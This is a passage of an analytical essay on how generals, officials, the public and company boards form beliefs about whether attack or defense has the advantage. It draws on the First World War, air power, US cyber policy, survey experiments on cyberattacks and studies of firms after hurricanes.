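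These distinctions give us a rough standard for judging beliefs. A hospital that runs ten-year-old software has good reason to think that AI has made it easier to attack, even if nobody has attacked it yet. A cloud company with automatic patching has much less reason to think so, even right after a breach. If both boards believe that AI generally favors attackers, at least one is relying on something other than its own organization's exposure.

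## How armies and governments formed their beliefs about attack and defense

Like company boards today, generals and ministers have held firm views about attack and defense on thin evidence. They often had to decide which was stronger before they could learn the answer from a war, and historians can compare what they believed with what they had seen. Leaders may misjudge the balance because they generalize from a formative experience, such as an invasion, or because they favor a belief that brings their organization money, prestige or freedom from supervision. They may also reason sensibly from poor data and still be wrong. The leaders below were not judging AI, but their record covers decades, longer than any study of beliefs about AI can yet cover.

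### The cult of the offensive before 1914

In the decades before the First World War, machine guns, barbed wire, repeating rifles and railways all strengthened defenders. Yet Van Evera (1984) argued in *The Cult of the Offensive* that Europeans increasingly believed attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short. One British general wrote that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens." Van Evera considered this belief one of the main causes of the war. He argued that Europeans had largely ignored evidence of the strength of defense from four recent wars: the American Civil War, Russia's wars against the Ottoman Empire in 1877–78 and Japan in 1904–05, and Britain's war against the Boers in South Africa.

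Some of the reasoning was plainly bad. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, tried to prove by arithmetic that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. But the attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders in both cases, and Foch left out the trenches. Suppose a man crossing open ground is five times as easy to hit as a man in a trench. Then the attackers' 20,000 bullets do as much harm as 4,000 would against men in the open, which is less than half the harm done by the defenders' 10,000.

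The four wars were more ambiguous than Van Evera suggests. In each of them, the side that had to take ground eventually won, but with terrible losses. The losses suggested that defense had grown stronger, but an observer could also reasonably have concluded from the outcomes that a determined attacker would still prevail. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi recognized what modern weapons could do and thought defense was the stronger form of fighting, but he still considered offense far superior in the conduct of a war as a whole.

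Smythe's *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* recounts that the political scientist Jack Snyder blamed armies' attachment to the offensive on poor relations between generals and civilian governments. Offensive plans suit a general staff because they justify a large, well-trained army and let officers choose the time and place of battle instead of waiting on the enemy or on politicians. This organizational interest helps explain why professional soldiers clung to the offensive. It explains less about civilians such as the French president, who declared that only the offensive suited the temperament of French soldiers.

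Armies also copied one another. *The Great War and Its Historiography* (Showalter, 2006) describes each state anxiously watching the others for innovations worth adopting. Russia's war minister saw his enemies preparing rapid attacks and concluded that Russia must do the same. Agreement among several general staffs was therefore much weaker evidence than independent judgments would have been.

In his later article on the causes of war, Van Evera concluded from historical cases that the perceived balance affects the risk of war more than the real one does. He illustrated the danger with a surprise move that turns a state's two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. The move gains little if conquest requires three-to-one superiority, but it could win the war if conquest requires only 1.5 to 1. A government that wrongly believes 1.5 to 1 is enough has just as strong a motive to move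 first as one that is right.

Other scholars doubt that the cult of the offensive explains 1914. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, found that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and provoked it anyway, because they wanted to dominate the continent. He concluded that neither the cult nor an illusion of a short war fits the record. Stig Förster had already called the General Staff's short-war illusion a myth in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges* (1995). Snyder disputed Lieber's reading in an exchange, *Correspondence* (2008).

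If Lieber is right, the German command understood modern war reasonably well, and its praise of the offensive reflected its policy more than a prediction that attacks would succeed. A general who tells his officers that attack always wins may only want them to be brave. Many of the statements Van Evera collected come from books and manuals written for soldiers or the public, so they are uncertain evidence of what the writers privately expected. But Lieber's argument is about Germany, and French and British commanders may still have misjudged the balance between attack and defense.

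In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Jack Levy argued that the concept of an offense-defense balance was too vague to support a theory. He also found that scholars disagreed about which side technology had favored in many periods. If scholars cannot agree even when they know how the wars turned out, a general who misjudged the balance beforehand was not necessarily irrational.

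### Bombers and fortresses

Believers in air power had almost nothing to study, whereas prewar generals had recent wars. *The Birth of a Domain* (Reid, 2019), a dissertation comparing early air power with computer conflict, found that hopes and fears about aircraft far exceeded their performance from 1903 to 1939. The day after Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909, the *Daily Mail* declared that British insularity had vanished. Thomas Edison said that an airplane could destroy a large city in five minutes. In 1915, British and French airmen made 141 attempts to bomb railway stations, and only three hit close enough to be useful. An American general testified in 1934 that his troops had lost only three horses during days of attacks by about 5,000 German aircraft in 1918.

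Demonstrations persuaded people more than these records did. In 1921 General William "Billy" Mitchell's pilots attacked the captured German battleship *Ostfriesland* with 2,000-pound bombs, and it sank within minutes of the final attack. The chief of the US Army's air service later said the tests had proved conclusively that aircraft could sink or disable any ship yet designed. Reid points out that the ship was moored and undefended, and that the pilots followed a script. The test showed that a bomb could sink a battleship, but not how often a bomber would get close enough to a moving ship that was shooting back.

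Reid goes too far in treating belief in the bomber as free of evidence. By his own figures, German airships dropped over 500,000 pounds of bombs on Britain during the war and killed or wounded nearly 2,000 people, or about nine per ton. Airplanes later proved deadlier. Richard Titmuss recounted in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950) that British air planners assumed each ton of bombs in a future war would cause 50 casualties, a figure they drew from raids on London late in the previous one. The average for all German raids on Britain in that war was about 16. The planners had real data but relied on the most destructive attacks. That choice was defensible because the next war's bombers would resemble the latest ones, but it made the threat look three times as deadly as the full record did.

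Airmen also had good reason to doubt that anyone could stop a bomber. A British report of 1932 called it "utterly impossible" to keep hostile aircraft from crossing a given line, because the sky was too vast to defend. At the time, fighter pilots had to find bombers largely by eye. Radar then let British controllers direct fighters to approaching bombers, and by 1940 the belief, roughly sound in 1932, was badly out of date. Airmen were wrong partly because they did not revise their views as the technology changed.

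Organizational interest was strong here too. Mitchell wanted an air force independent of the army, and an independent service needed a task that armies and navies could not perform, such as bombing the enemy's cities and factories. American leaders then presented the long-range B-17 bomber to the public as a coastal defense weapon, and in 1938 a group of B-17s intercepted an Italian liner more than 600 miles out to sea to demonstrate this use. Brigadier General Kilbourne of the US Army had said that people who believed aircraft could defend the country lacked judgment, but the rest of the army was competing with its airmen for money. Interest cannot explain everyone's belief, though. Edison and H. G. Wells had no air force to fund, and in Wells's 1908 novel a light air attack makes New York surrender.

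The French army came out of the same war believing the opposite about fighting on land. It had opened the war in 1914 with attacks that brought heavy casualties, and about 1.4 million French soldiers had died by the war's end. Afterward its instructors taught that firepower decided battles and that commanders should attack only slowly, under tight control and behind massed artillery. Around 1930 France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border with Germany. In 1940 the Germans sent their main attack through the Ardennes forest, beyond the strongest forts, and defeated France in six weeks.

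The First World War pushed French beliefs toward defense even though Germany had invaded France in 1914 and occupied its northern departments for four years, so being attacked does not always teach people that attack is easy. French soldiers had also made attacks of their own and watched them fail. An army learns about offense by attacking as well as by being attacked, whereas a company defending its computers rarely launches attacks and sees few of those that criminals abandon. The French experience therefore gives little reason to expect a breach to push a board's beliefs toward defense.

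Even in France, the experience of the trenches may not have been the main reason the army turned to defense. Elizabeth Kier argued in *Imagining War* (1997) that French planning stayed fairly offensive for much of the 1920s, when memories of the trenches were freshest. In her account, the decisive change came in 1928, when politicians cut military service to one year. French officers believed that conscripts with so little training could only defend, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. The case also counts against simple theories that generals prefer to attack because it serves their organization's interests.

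### Computer attacks and American policy

*Strategic Impacts of the Cyber Offense/Defense Balance* (Huntley and Shives, 2025) reports that, until recently, most strategists assumed offense dominates in cyberspace. Reid traced how American officials talked about computer attacks between 1986 and 2014, when they had seen many intrusions but no catastrophe. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and clogged much of the early internet within twelve hours. Administrators removed it in two days, and it did no permanent damage. A government official still told Congress in 1989 that slight changes to the code could have caused widespread harm. In 1991 the security expert Winn Schwartau warned Congress of "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to occur."

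These officials were judging the attack that might have happened. This is sometimes wise, because a bug that almost destroys data does reveal a weakness. But it also means that a harmless worm counts as evidence that offense is strong, just as a destructive one would, so hardly any incident can count as evidence that offense is weak.

Reid argues that such beliefs shaped policy. His first example is the Computer Emergency Response Team, a center for reporting flaws and attacks that the Defense Department set up in late 1988. But the testimony he quotes to explain that decision comes from 1989, so it can't have caused it. His evidence is better for 1998, when the Pentagon created a task force to defend its networks. In an unannounced exercise the year before, hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly penetrated nearly every network they attacked. Then, in February 1998,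 intruders spent weeks inside military computers while Washington was sending troops to the Middle East to confront Iraq. The deputy defense secretary told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a genuine cyberwar, but the intruders were two 16-year-olds in California and an 18-year-old in Israel, who said they had done it for fun.

Officials thus had plenty of evidence that breaking in was easy, but they lacked evidence that an intruder could then cripple a country. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay identified this gap in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015). In Huntley and Shives's summary, people mistake ease of deception for ease of attack. An intruder gets in by passing for someone who belongs there, perhaps with a stolen password. This works as long as the intruder attracts little attention, but causing serious damage tends to expose the deception. Defenders can deceive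 too, for example by planting false files that waste an intruder's time and reveal the intrusion.

Smythe separates espionage and brief disruption, which are cheap, from what he calls degradation, lasting damage to a network or the machinery it controls. Only 40 of the 272 recorded cyber operations that governments conducted against rival states between 2000 and 2016, about 15%, did significant damage of that kind. Yet 70% of Americans feared a devastating attack on infrastructure or finance. In 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" that might shut down power grids. Smythe compares that scenario with the 2003 blackout, which affected nearly 50 million Americans but was largely over within two days.

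Smythe concludes that defense has the advantage, but his numbers don't establish this. Governments may have done little damage because doing more was difficult or because they chose restraint, which is how the Cato Institute interpreted data from the same years. When he judges the balance, Smythe also sets aside theft and disruption, such as an attack that locks a hospital out of its patient records for a week. Those are the attacks that companies mostly face.

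Officials also had contrary evidence but made little use of it. In January 1999 the defense analyst William Arkin reported that a secretive Pentagon unit had long tried to work out how to hack Iraq and found the task daunting. Reid found almost no trace of Arkin's report in the policy debate. By contrast, a story that the NSA had crippled an Iraqi network with a virus hidden in a printer, which began as an April Fools' joke in a computer magazine, spread through the press and into a book on cybersecurity.

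No one had suffered a catastrophic computer attack, so officials based these beliefs on their experience of other kinds of attack. In 2007 the director of national intelligence told President Bush that if terrorists erased the records of several large financial firms, the economic damage would exceed that of September 11. Bush asked for a computer-security equivalent of the Manhattan Project, and the meeting led to a proposed five-year program costing $40 billion. The memory of September 11 made the harm easy to picture, but it gave officials no information about how hard it would be to erase a bank's backups.

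Agencies also had interests of their own. The journalist Shane Harris accused Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, of exaggerating the threat to win public support for his agency's powers. Self-interest is hard to distinguish from sincere belief here, because an official who deals with intrusions every day could sincerely believe the threat is large. Secrecy makes this even harder. Huntley and Shives argue that hidden capabilities leave gaps in the evidence, which people easily fill with assumptions that suit them.

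Reid sees the resemblance between early air power and computer conflict as support for his general theory that people feel optimistic about a new form of war when they think offense is strong, and afraid when they cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. But American officials knew the history of air power and drew on it. In 1995 the leaders of the US Air Force compared the military use of information with the military use of the air before and after the Wright brothers. Later volumes, including the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), used air defense and the railways of 1914 as analogies. Beliefs about the two forms of war may therefore look alike partly because people copied the earlier ones. Reid accepts that his account of policy debates does not prove his theory by itself, and he tested parts of the theory separately in a survey experiment.

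### Cases chosen because someone was wrong

Scholars study 1914, the bomber and the Maginot Line largely because the beliefs behind them seem to have failed so badly, so these cases are a poor guide to how often such beliefs fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments judged twenty new weapons before using them in war, and that they overrated attack five times, overrated defense five times and were right ten times. An author who studies only three of the cases in which governments overrated attack will find a bias toward offense in each, even though the errors across all twenty were evenly split.

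Knowing the outcome also changes which evidence looks important. In 1910 the Boer War was one of several wars with mixed lessons, but it looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about the trenches of the First World War. Historians have argued over the First World War's origins for more than a century, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived. *The New History of World War I* points out that 1914 largely inspired the theory of the offense-defense balance, and that scholars then frequently used the same war to test it. This is a weak test, because a theory will usually fit the case that suggested it.

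Dan Reiter avoided part of this problem in *Crucible of Beliefs* (1996) by comparing many small states, whether or not their choices had ended badly. He asked why some allied with a great power after each world war while others stayed neutral. If states respond to danger, the most threatened should seek allies. If they learn from formative experience, they should keep a policy that worked in the last war and abandon one that failed. Reiter found that a state's own wartime experience predicted its choice well, and that the level of threat added little to the prediction.

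Belgium was neutral in 1914, was invaded by Germany, and signed a military agreement with France in 1920. The Netherlands, Denmark and Norway stayed out of that war and remained neutral afterward. Germany invaded all three in 1940, and all three joined NATO in 1949. Sweden and Switzerland, which had stayed out of both wars, did not join. The Dutch knew in 1914 that neutrality had not protected Belgium, yet they gave up their own only after an invasion. Being invaded seems to have changed policy when knowing about a neighbor's invasion had not.

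This is the closest military parallel to a board that changes its mind after its own breach but not after a competitor's. But the study is about alliances, and a government can seek allies without believing that offense is strong. Experience also did not always determine policy. Belgium returned to neutrality in 1936, while Germany was rearming. The Dutch may also have had a sound reason to discount the Belgian example, because Belgium lay on the German army's route to Paris in 1914 and most of the Netherlands did not.

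## Experiments and before-and-after surveys of people facing cyberattacks

Experiments can compare how people respond with and without a cyberattack. Historians can't make that comparison for a real event, such as by rerunning 1940 without the German invasion to see whether the Dutch would have given up neutrality anyway. Experimenters write a short scenario, called a vignette, include an attack in some copies but not others, and hand out the copies at random. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the attack in the scenario caused the difference. A few researchers have also surveyed people around the time of a real attack. These surveys are more realistic, but something other than the attack could explain the results.

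A cyberattack might simply alarm people. It might polarize them, making worried people more worried and calm people calmer. Or they might learn from it, in which case those who knew least should change their minds most, and nobody should change their mind more than the evidence warrants. Each possibility has some support, mostly from studies of students and online volunteers who had no organization to protect.

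### Judging who was behind an attack

Few of these experiments have a correct answer to compare people's beliefs with. Gomez (2019), in *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations*, designed one that does. He told participants how often states are behind damaging cyber operations and how accurately investigators trace an attack to its source. He then asked how likely it was that a suspected country was responsible. By Bayes' rule, the answer was at most 14.3%, and actually slightly lower because the base rate covered all states while the question was about only one.

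An example with invented figures shows how the answer can be that low. Suppose states carry out 4% of attacks and investigators are right 80% of the time. Of 1,000 attacks, states are behind 40, and investigators correctly blame a state for 32 of them. They also wrongly blame a state for 192 of the other 960. A state is therefore guilty in only 32 of the 224 cases in which investigators blame one, or 14.3%.

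Participants used the information, as Gomez explained in a summary of the work, but two things pushed their estimates too high. They were more willing to blame a country with a history of belligerence, even when other information pointed away from it. They also gave higher estimates if they read about the investigators' accuracy before reading the base rate. The order effect is more clearly an error, because the order in which people read two facts has no bearing on who carried out the attack. Adjusting for a country's reputation may have been partly sensible, since reputation is some evidence of who was responsible.

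A board usually gets its facts in the worse order, hearing what investigators concluded about its own breach before it hears how common such breaches are, if it hears that at all. But Gomez's findings may not apply to boards, because the participants were online recruits standing in for political leaders, and they judged who had attacked, not how easy attacking is.

Irrelevant details can also change beliefs. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave laboratory participants a series of clues within a story and repeatedly asked for their beliefs about a question with a correct Bayesian answer. Participants systematically revised their beliefs even after reading clues that had no value as evidence. Accounts of breaches often include such details, like a mocking ransom note or the fact that the intruders struck on Christmas Eve.

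Security professionals make related mistakes. Researchers observed 139 professional red teamers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems, during a two-day exercise and found extensive evidence of confirmation bias. The wording of a problem also affected the red teamers' decisions. *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* examines whether defenders can use such errors against intruders. An intruder who ignores base rates might waste time on a decoy because it looks valuable, without considering how many such targets are fake. In the experiment, expert red teamers completed a survey of their biases before going on simulated missions.

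Victims of an attack may become too sure of who did it. One group of researchers proposed that the targets of an unclaimed attack feel more anger than onlookers do, and that anger makes people confident and eager to blame someone. Their vignette experiment about a terrorist attack gave the idea some support. Confidence matters because people act on it. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,025 Americans on how sure people need to be of the attacker's identity before they support an economic, diplomatic or military response. Directors face a similar choice when investigators tell them that AI "probably" wrote the attacker's emails. If anger affects directors in the same way, those at the attacked organization would treat that finding as certain sooner than those at a competitor reading the same account.

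### Does inexperience cause dread?

Gomez and Villar (2018), in *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*, argued that people dread cyberattacks because they have so little experience of them. In their view, people who lack examples fall back on mental shortcuts, such as assuming that if one country's power plants are vulnerable, another's are too.

To test this, they asked university students to imagine being a senior official. In some versions of the scenario, a cyberattack had hit power plants in the student's own imaginary country, in a very similar country, or in both. The students then rated how threatening cyberspace was on a ten-point scale. The results below are for 120 students from outside computing, 30 in each group.

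| Where the attack happened | Average perceived threat |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.2 |
| The other country only | 5.7 |
| Their own country only | About 5.4, worked out from the overall average |
| Both countries | 6.7 |

The averages imply that an attack on the students' own country alone raised perceived threat by about 1.3 points, nearly as much as the 1.5 points for a foreign attack. Gomez and Villar wrote that the domestic attack alone made no difference, because that group's ratings weren't significantly different from those of students who read about no attack. They proposed that the foreign attack primes people to be frightened by the domestic one. But with only 30 students in each group, one of two similar effects can easily pass a significance test while the other fails. The simpler reading is that either attack raised perceived threat by a little over a point and the two effects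 added up.

On that reading, the students reacted about as strongly to an attack on a neighbor as to one on their own country, unlike the Dutch government in 1914. This is reasonable, because the vignette described the two countries as nearly identical, so an attack on either was similar evidence about both. It also shows a limit of vignettes, since reading that your imaginary country has lost power is not much like losing power yourself. The experiment probably misses whatever personal experience adds beyond information.

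Gomez and Villar ran the same test on 112 students of computer science and related subjects and found no significant effect of either attack. They took this to support their view that knowledge prevents inappropriate dread. But the estimated effects on these students were a little over half as large as those on the other participants, and the experiment was too small to detect effects of that size reliably. The computing students also rated cyberspace as slightly more threatening overall than the others did (5.7 against 5.5). Knowledge may have made them react less to each attack, but there is no sign that it made them less worried in general.

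The experiment provides even less evidence about experience, because Gomez and Villar didn't compare experienced people with inexperienced ones. They gave everyone the same scant information and assumed that this produced uncertainty. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Understanding public reactions to cybersecurity incidents* also argues that people react more strongly to incidents when they have no personal experience of them. This is plausible, and it implies that a company's first serious breach would be frightening partly because it is the first, but that the experience would make later breaches less frightening. To test this, researchers would need to compare people who had handled many attacks with people who had handled few.

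### Where experts disagree with the public

Reid came closer to such a comparison. In a survey for his dissertation, he asked the same questions of 987 US residents, recruited online, and 64 people who worked in or with the US government and knew more than most about cyber conflict. More than a third of these experts had worked in the field for at least ten years. The experts were more worried than the public and much more in favor of offense.

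| | US residents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about computer hackers | 56% | 73% |
| Prefer an offensive national cyber strategy for the next decade | 38.5% | 62.5% |
| Preferred budget, from 0 (all defense) to 10 (all offense) | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Call a rival's intrusion offensive even if its aim is to improve the rival's own defenses | 44% | 83% |

Reid considered the expert sample too small for significance tests. It is too small for some questions, such as the last one in the table, which only 18 experts answered. But all 64 chose between the two strategies, and chance would almost never produce a gap of 24 points. The more serious problem is that the experts may not be typical, because Reid recruited them by asking them individually. They also worked in or near the armed forces and may have favored offense for the same reasons that airmen favored bombers.

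Someone who believes that offense has the advantage might also well want to spend more on defense, rather than adopt an offensive strategy. Reid expected people who believe in the power of offense to spend money on it, and he counted the public's preference for defense as evidence against his theory.

The answers about intrusions are easier to interpret, and they look like a small security dilemma. Of the 16 experts who considered a case in which the United States broke into a rival's network to learn how to protect its own, 11 called the operation defensive. Only 3 of 18 said the same when a rival did this to the United States for the same reason. Ordinary Americans were more even-handed, with 61% calling the American operation defensive and 56% the rival's. But they viewed cyber defense differently from other kinds of defense. When asked how best to strengthen defenses, a third of those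 asked about cyber chose probing the enemy, compared with fewer than a tenth of those asked about land, sea or air.

Reid's experts knew more than Gomez and Villar's computing students, but they were still worried. Technical knowledge may weaken people's reaction to a single story, while a career spent on threats may raise their general level of worry. Neither experiment can separate these two effects, and Reid didn't expose anyone to an attack.

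### Surveys around two hospital attacks

In *Fear over facts* (2024), Dor, Shandler and colleagues used rare data from surveys of the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. People who already saw cyberattacks as threatening felt significantly more threatened afterward, while those who had thought them harmless became more convinced of that. Dor and colleagues attributed this to motivated reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence to fit what one already believes.

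Random error in the answers is unlikely to explain the result, because it would have pulled the two groups' answers together, and they moved apart. People who give an extreme answer to one survey tend to give a milder one to the next, because extreme answers are partly due to chance.

Under Bayes' rule, two people who agree on what an event is evidence for should move in the same direction, wherever they start. Suppose that a break-in at a hospital is 1.5 times as likely if cyberattacks are a grave danger, and that a quick recovery is 1.5 times as likely if they are not. When a hospital suffers a break-in and recovers quickly, the two facts cancel out, and nobody's confidence should change. But a worried person who thinks only about the break-in will go from 70% to 78% confidence in the danger, while a calm person who thinks only about the recovery will go from 30% to 22%. Each reasons correctly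 from one fact but mistakenly ignores the other. A board could split in this way after a breach if the head of security describes how the intruders got in and the finance director describes how little they took.

In the other hospital attack, on the night of September 9, 2020, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays) disabled thirty servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital in Germany. The hospital sent a 78-year-old patient awaiting emergency surgery to another city, and she died soon afterward. The attackers had not meant to hit a hospital, and they handed over the key to unlock the files when the police told them they had.

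About three weeks later, researchers surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state. They had no earlier survey, so they compared residents who knew of the attack with similar residents who didn't. Those who knew were less confident that the German government could prevent future cyberattacks, by 0.2 points on a six-point scale. They also felt more anger and dread. Confidence in the government was higher among angrier people and lower among those who felt more dread.

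By the researchers' own figures, the effects of anger and dread on confidence nearly cancel, which doesn't support their conclusion that confidence fell because dread outweighed anger. Knowing about the attack raised anger by 0.493 points, and each point of anger went with 0.135 points more confidence, a gain of 0.067. It raised dread by 0.163 points, and each point of dread went with 0.370 points less confidence, a loss of about 0.06. Almost all of the fall therefore came from something else. It may have been ordinary learning, since anyone who hears that criminals have shut down a major hospital has some reason to doubt that the government can stop such attacks. Or people who follow the news closely may have had less confidence to begin with.

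Other experiments found no general loss of trust. In *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti showed simulated attacks on critical infrastructure to 607 Americans, 594 Britons and 627 Israelis, and concluded that cyberattacks don't undermine trust in government. These results may be compatible with those from Düsseldorf, because a simulation is milder than a real attack nearby, and people can lose confidence in a government's computer security without trusting the government less overall.

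What people learn after an attack may matter as much as the attack itself. Among Düsseldorf respondents who knew a lot about the incident, such as how it ended, awareness of the attack was no longer associated with significantly higher dread. The researchers advised officials to release more information once the press has the story. Ryan Shandler, a political scientist who has worked on many of these studies, explained the reasoning in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024): "When faced with the unknown, people conjure visions of doom." But the Düsseldorf respondents were not randomly assigned to learn more or less, so perhaps calm people are just more willing to read about frightening events. Only about 50 people knew every detail the survey asked about. The finding needs to be tested in an experiment that gives out the details at random.

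Deaths from a cyberattack seem to affect people more than the break-in itself does. In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, Snider, Shandler and colleagues exposed 1,022 Israelis to simulated lethal and nonlethal cyberattacks to see how perceived threat affects support for intrusive security measures. In experiments summarized in Jerusalem Multidisciplinary College's *Does mass surveillance really prevent cyberterrorism*, support for government surveillance rose when an attack killed people but not when it did only financial or digital damage. A death shows how much harm an attack can do, but it can be poor evidence of how difficult the attack was. The Düsseldorf attackers, for example, reached the hospital by accident. Most companies that are attacked suffer only financial and digital damage, so experiments with lethal attacks probably overstate how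 strongly a typical breach affects its victims.

### Feeling threatened without an attack

People can feel more threatened even if nobody has attacked them. In 2021 a political scientist asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbor was about to acquire its first nuclear weapon. Some imagined leading a country much more powerful than the neighbor, and others one of similar power. Both groups read that there was the same 10% chance the neighbor would eventually use the weapon against them, but those leading the more powerful country felt more threatened.

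A larger experiment in 2024 with 1,434 American adults gave a similar result. Participants in the role of a powerful country's leader were more likely than those leading a weak country to think the neighbor had aggressive intentions. They were also more confident in that judgment and much more willing to strike first. The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful leads people to rely on gut instinct and existing beliefs. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia's power was growing were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats.

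However, the scenarios varied the odds of a successful attack as well as power. Leaders of powerful countries read that a strike on the neighbor's nuclear sites had a 90% chance of success, compared with 10% for leaders of equal countries and 5% for leaders of weak ones. People may take a danger more seriously when they can do something about it. If so, the experiments show that a promising opportunity to attack raises perceived threat, which fits Jervis's idea of the temptation to strike first.

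Nuclear rivals are very different from company boards, but the finding suggests a complication. A company might triple its security staff after a breach and be more alarmed a year later than in the week of the attack. The breach may have caused the alarm, or the larger team may feel more capable of acting and so see more to act on. Researchers studying companies after attacks would need to separate these explanations.

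A talk can also change people's views on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who estimated the risk that AI poses to human existence before and after an event at Harvard University. Fifty-four didn't change their estimates, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them, for an average rise of 6 percentage points. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most, while initial estimates didn't significantly predict who would change.

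This result differs from the Israeli one, where earlier opinions determined the direction of the change. It is consistent with learning, because new information should matter most to people who have the least. It is also consistent with persuasion, because newcomers are easier to persuade whether or not the speakers are right.

### Alarm, polarization or learning

The three accounts are hard to tell apart because an average can hide a split. If half a group is worried and becomes two points more so, while the other half is calm and becomes one point calmer, the average rises by half a point. A researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that the attack alarmed people. Gomez and Villar's results allow a rough check, because they asked the students beforehand how much they trusted cyberspace. Among those who read only about the foreign attack, distrustful students rated the threat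 2.2 points higher than trusting ones. Among those who read about both attacks, the gap was only 0.8 points. If attacks polarized the students, the gap should have been wider among those who read about both. The groups were small, but it looks more like the second attack alarmed people who had been calm.

The evidence for polarization is stronger from the real attack in Israel than from the vignette experiments. This may be because a vignette gives everyone the same few sentences, while a real attack produces days of news, from which worried and calm people can each pick the facts that fit how they already feel. If so, vignettes will tend to understate polarization, and the long internal investigation that follows a company's own breach will give its directors many facts to choose from.

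Foiled attacks would offer a good way to test whether people learn from news of cyberattacks or simply react with alarm. Shandler, Dor and Canetti (2022), in *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, described the FBI's announcement that it had stopped an attack on a Boston hospital before it did any damage, and argued that such incidents can still do hidden political harm. News of a successful defense is, if anything, evidence that defense works. It should therefore make someone who is learning about the offense-defense balance slightly less inclined to believe that attackers have the advantage, whereas someone reacting to the words "cyberattack" and "hospital" will become more inclined to believe it. An experimenter could give people the same story with the attack either succeeding or failing, and compare their beliefs about who has the advantage.

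### Threat is not the offense-defense balance

Nearly all of these researchers measured how threatened people felt, how much dread they felt or whom they trusted, not whether they believed attacking is easier than defending. Even perceived threat has several parts, which can move in opposite directions. In the Israeli survey reported in INSS's *Cyberattack and Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere*, the perceived likelihood of a combined cyberattack and foreign influence campaign rose from 35% to 44% between one wave and the next, while the share of people who expected it to do serious damage fell from 44% to 34%. A single question about "threat" might have shown a rise, a fall or no change. People can also feel more threatened because there are more attackers, even if each attack has become harder to carry out.

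The Düsseldorf question about whether the government can prevent attacks comes closest to measuring beliefs about the offense-defense balance, but it concerns one defender's competence. A German who answers "no" might think that attackers have the advantage everywhere or only that German officials are bad at their jobs. Directors' judgments about their own breach are ambiguous in the same way.

The participants also answered alone. Gomez and Villar acknowledged that they had left out the organization around the decision-maker, and suggested repeating their experiment with people who could talk to colleagues. Discussion might correct individual errors if somebody knows the base rate, or make them worse if the first person to speak has the most vivid story. The students also had nothing at stake, whereas directors have to answer to shareholders and regulators for what they conclude.

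*Are You Sure?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 303 people worked with AI agents that had become a channel for attack. The researchers recorded who noticed anything odd, who identified the problem correctly, how severe people later judged the attack to be and whether their trust in such agents changed. Beforehand, 96% were at least moderately confident they could spot risks in AI systems, and 76% said they often checked AI outputs. The experiment tests how well people notice an attack on the AI they use. Someone who trusts an agent less afterward has learned about that kind of software, but may still have no opinion on whether criminals or security teams gain more from AI.

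A direct test would use people who make these decisions, such as directors and chief information security officers. All of them would read about the same breach and see the same industry statistics. A randomly chosen half would read that investigators had established that AI ran the intrusion, and the other half that human criminals ran it using the same method. Within each half, some would read that the victim was their own company and others that it was a competitor with the same systems. Everyone would then estimate how many of 1,000 similar companies intruders would breach next year, and how many they would breach if neither side had AI. The difference between a person's two estimates would measure how much they believe AI has changed the risk. If that difference were larger among people who had read about their own company, salience would be the likely cause, because both groups would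 have had the same evidence.

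## How companies change course after an attack or a near hit

Hurricanes are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on company leaders outside the laboratory. A hurricane wrecks one county and spares the next, which reminds managers in the spared county of the danger without leaving them any damage to repair. Those managers have had a near hit (most researchers call it a near miss), an event that struck others nearby, or almost struck, but left their own organization unharmed. Economists have compared what companies did after near hits with what similar companies did elsewhere. These studies are the strongest evidence on how organizations react because they track managers' actual financial decisions. But the economists inferred managers' beliefs from cash balances, loan prices and pay contracts instead of asking about them, and these measures are only distantly related to beliefs about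 AI.

### Companies that a hurricane spared

Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, chose to study hurricanes because one hurricane doesn't change the chance of another. About two a year have struck the US mainland since 1850, with no trend up or down. They also found that a county was no more likely than usual to be hit in the two years after a hurricane passed nearby. A hurricane in the next county therefore gives a manager no reason to think that the danger at home has grown.

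The study took the 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that did more than $5 billion of damage, and sorted nearly 12,000 US companies into three groups by the location of their headquarters. The disaster zone was every county with any damage, the neighborhood was the five undamaged counties nearest to each of those, and the comparison group was the rest of the country. Neighborhood counties were on average 35 miles from the closest damaged county, which usually had very little damage.

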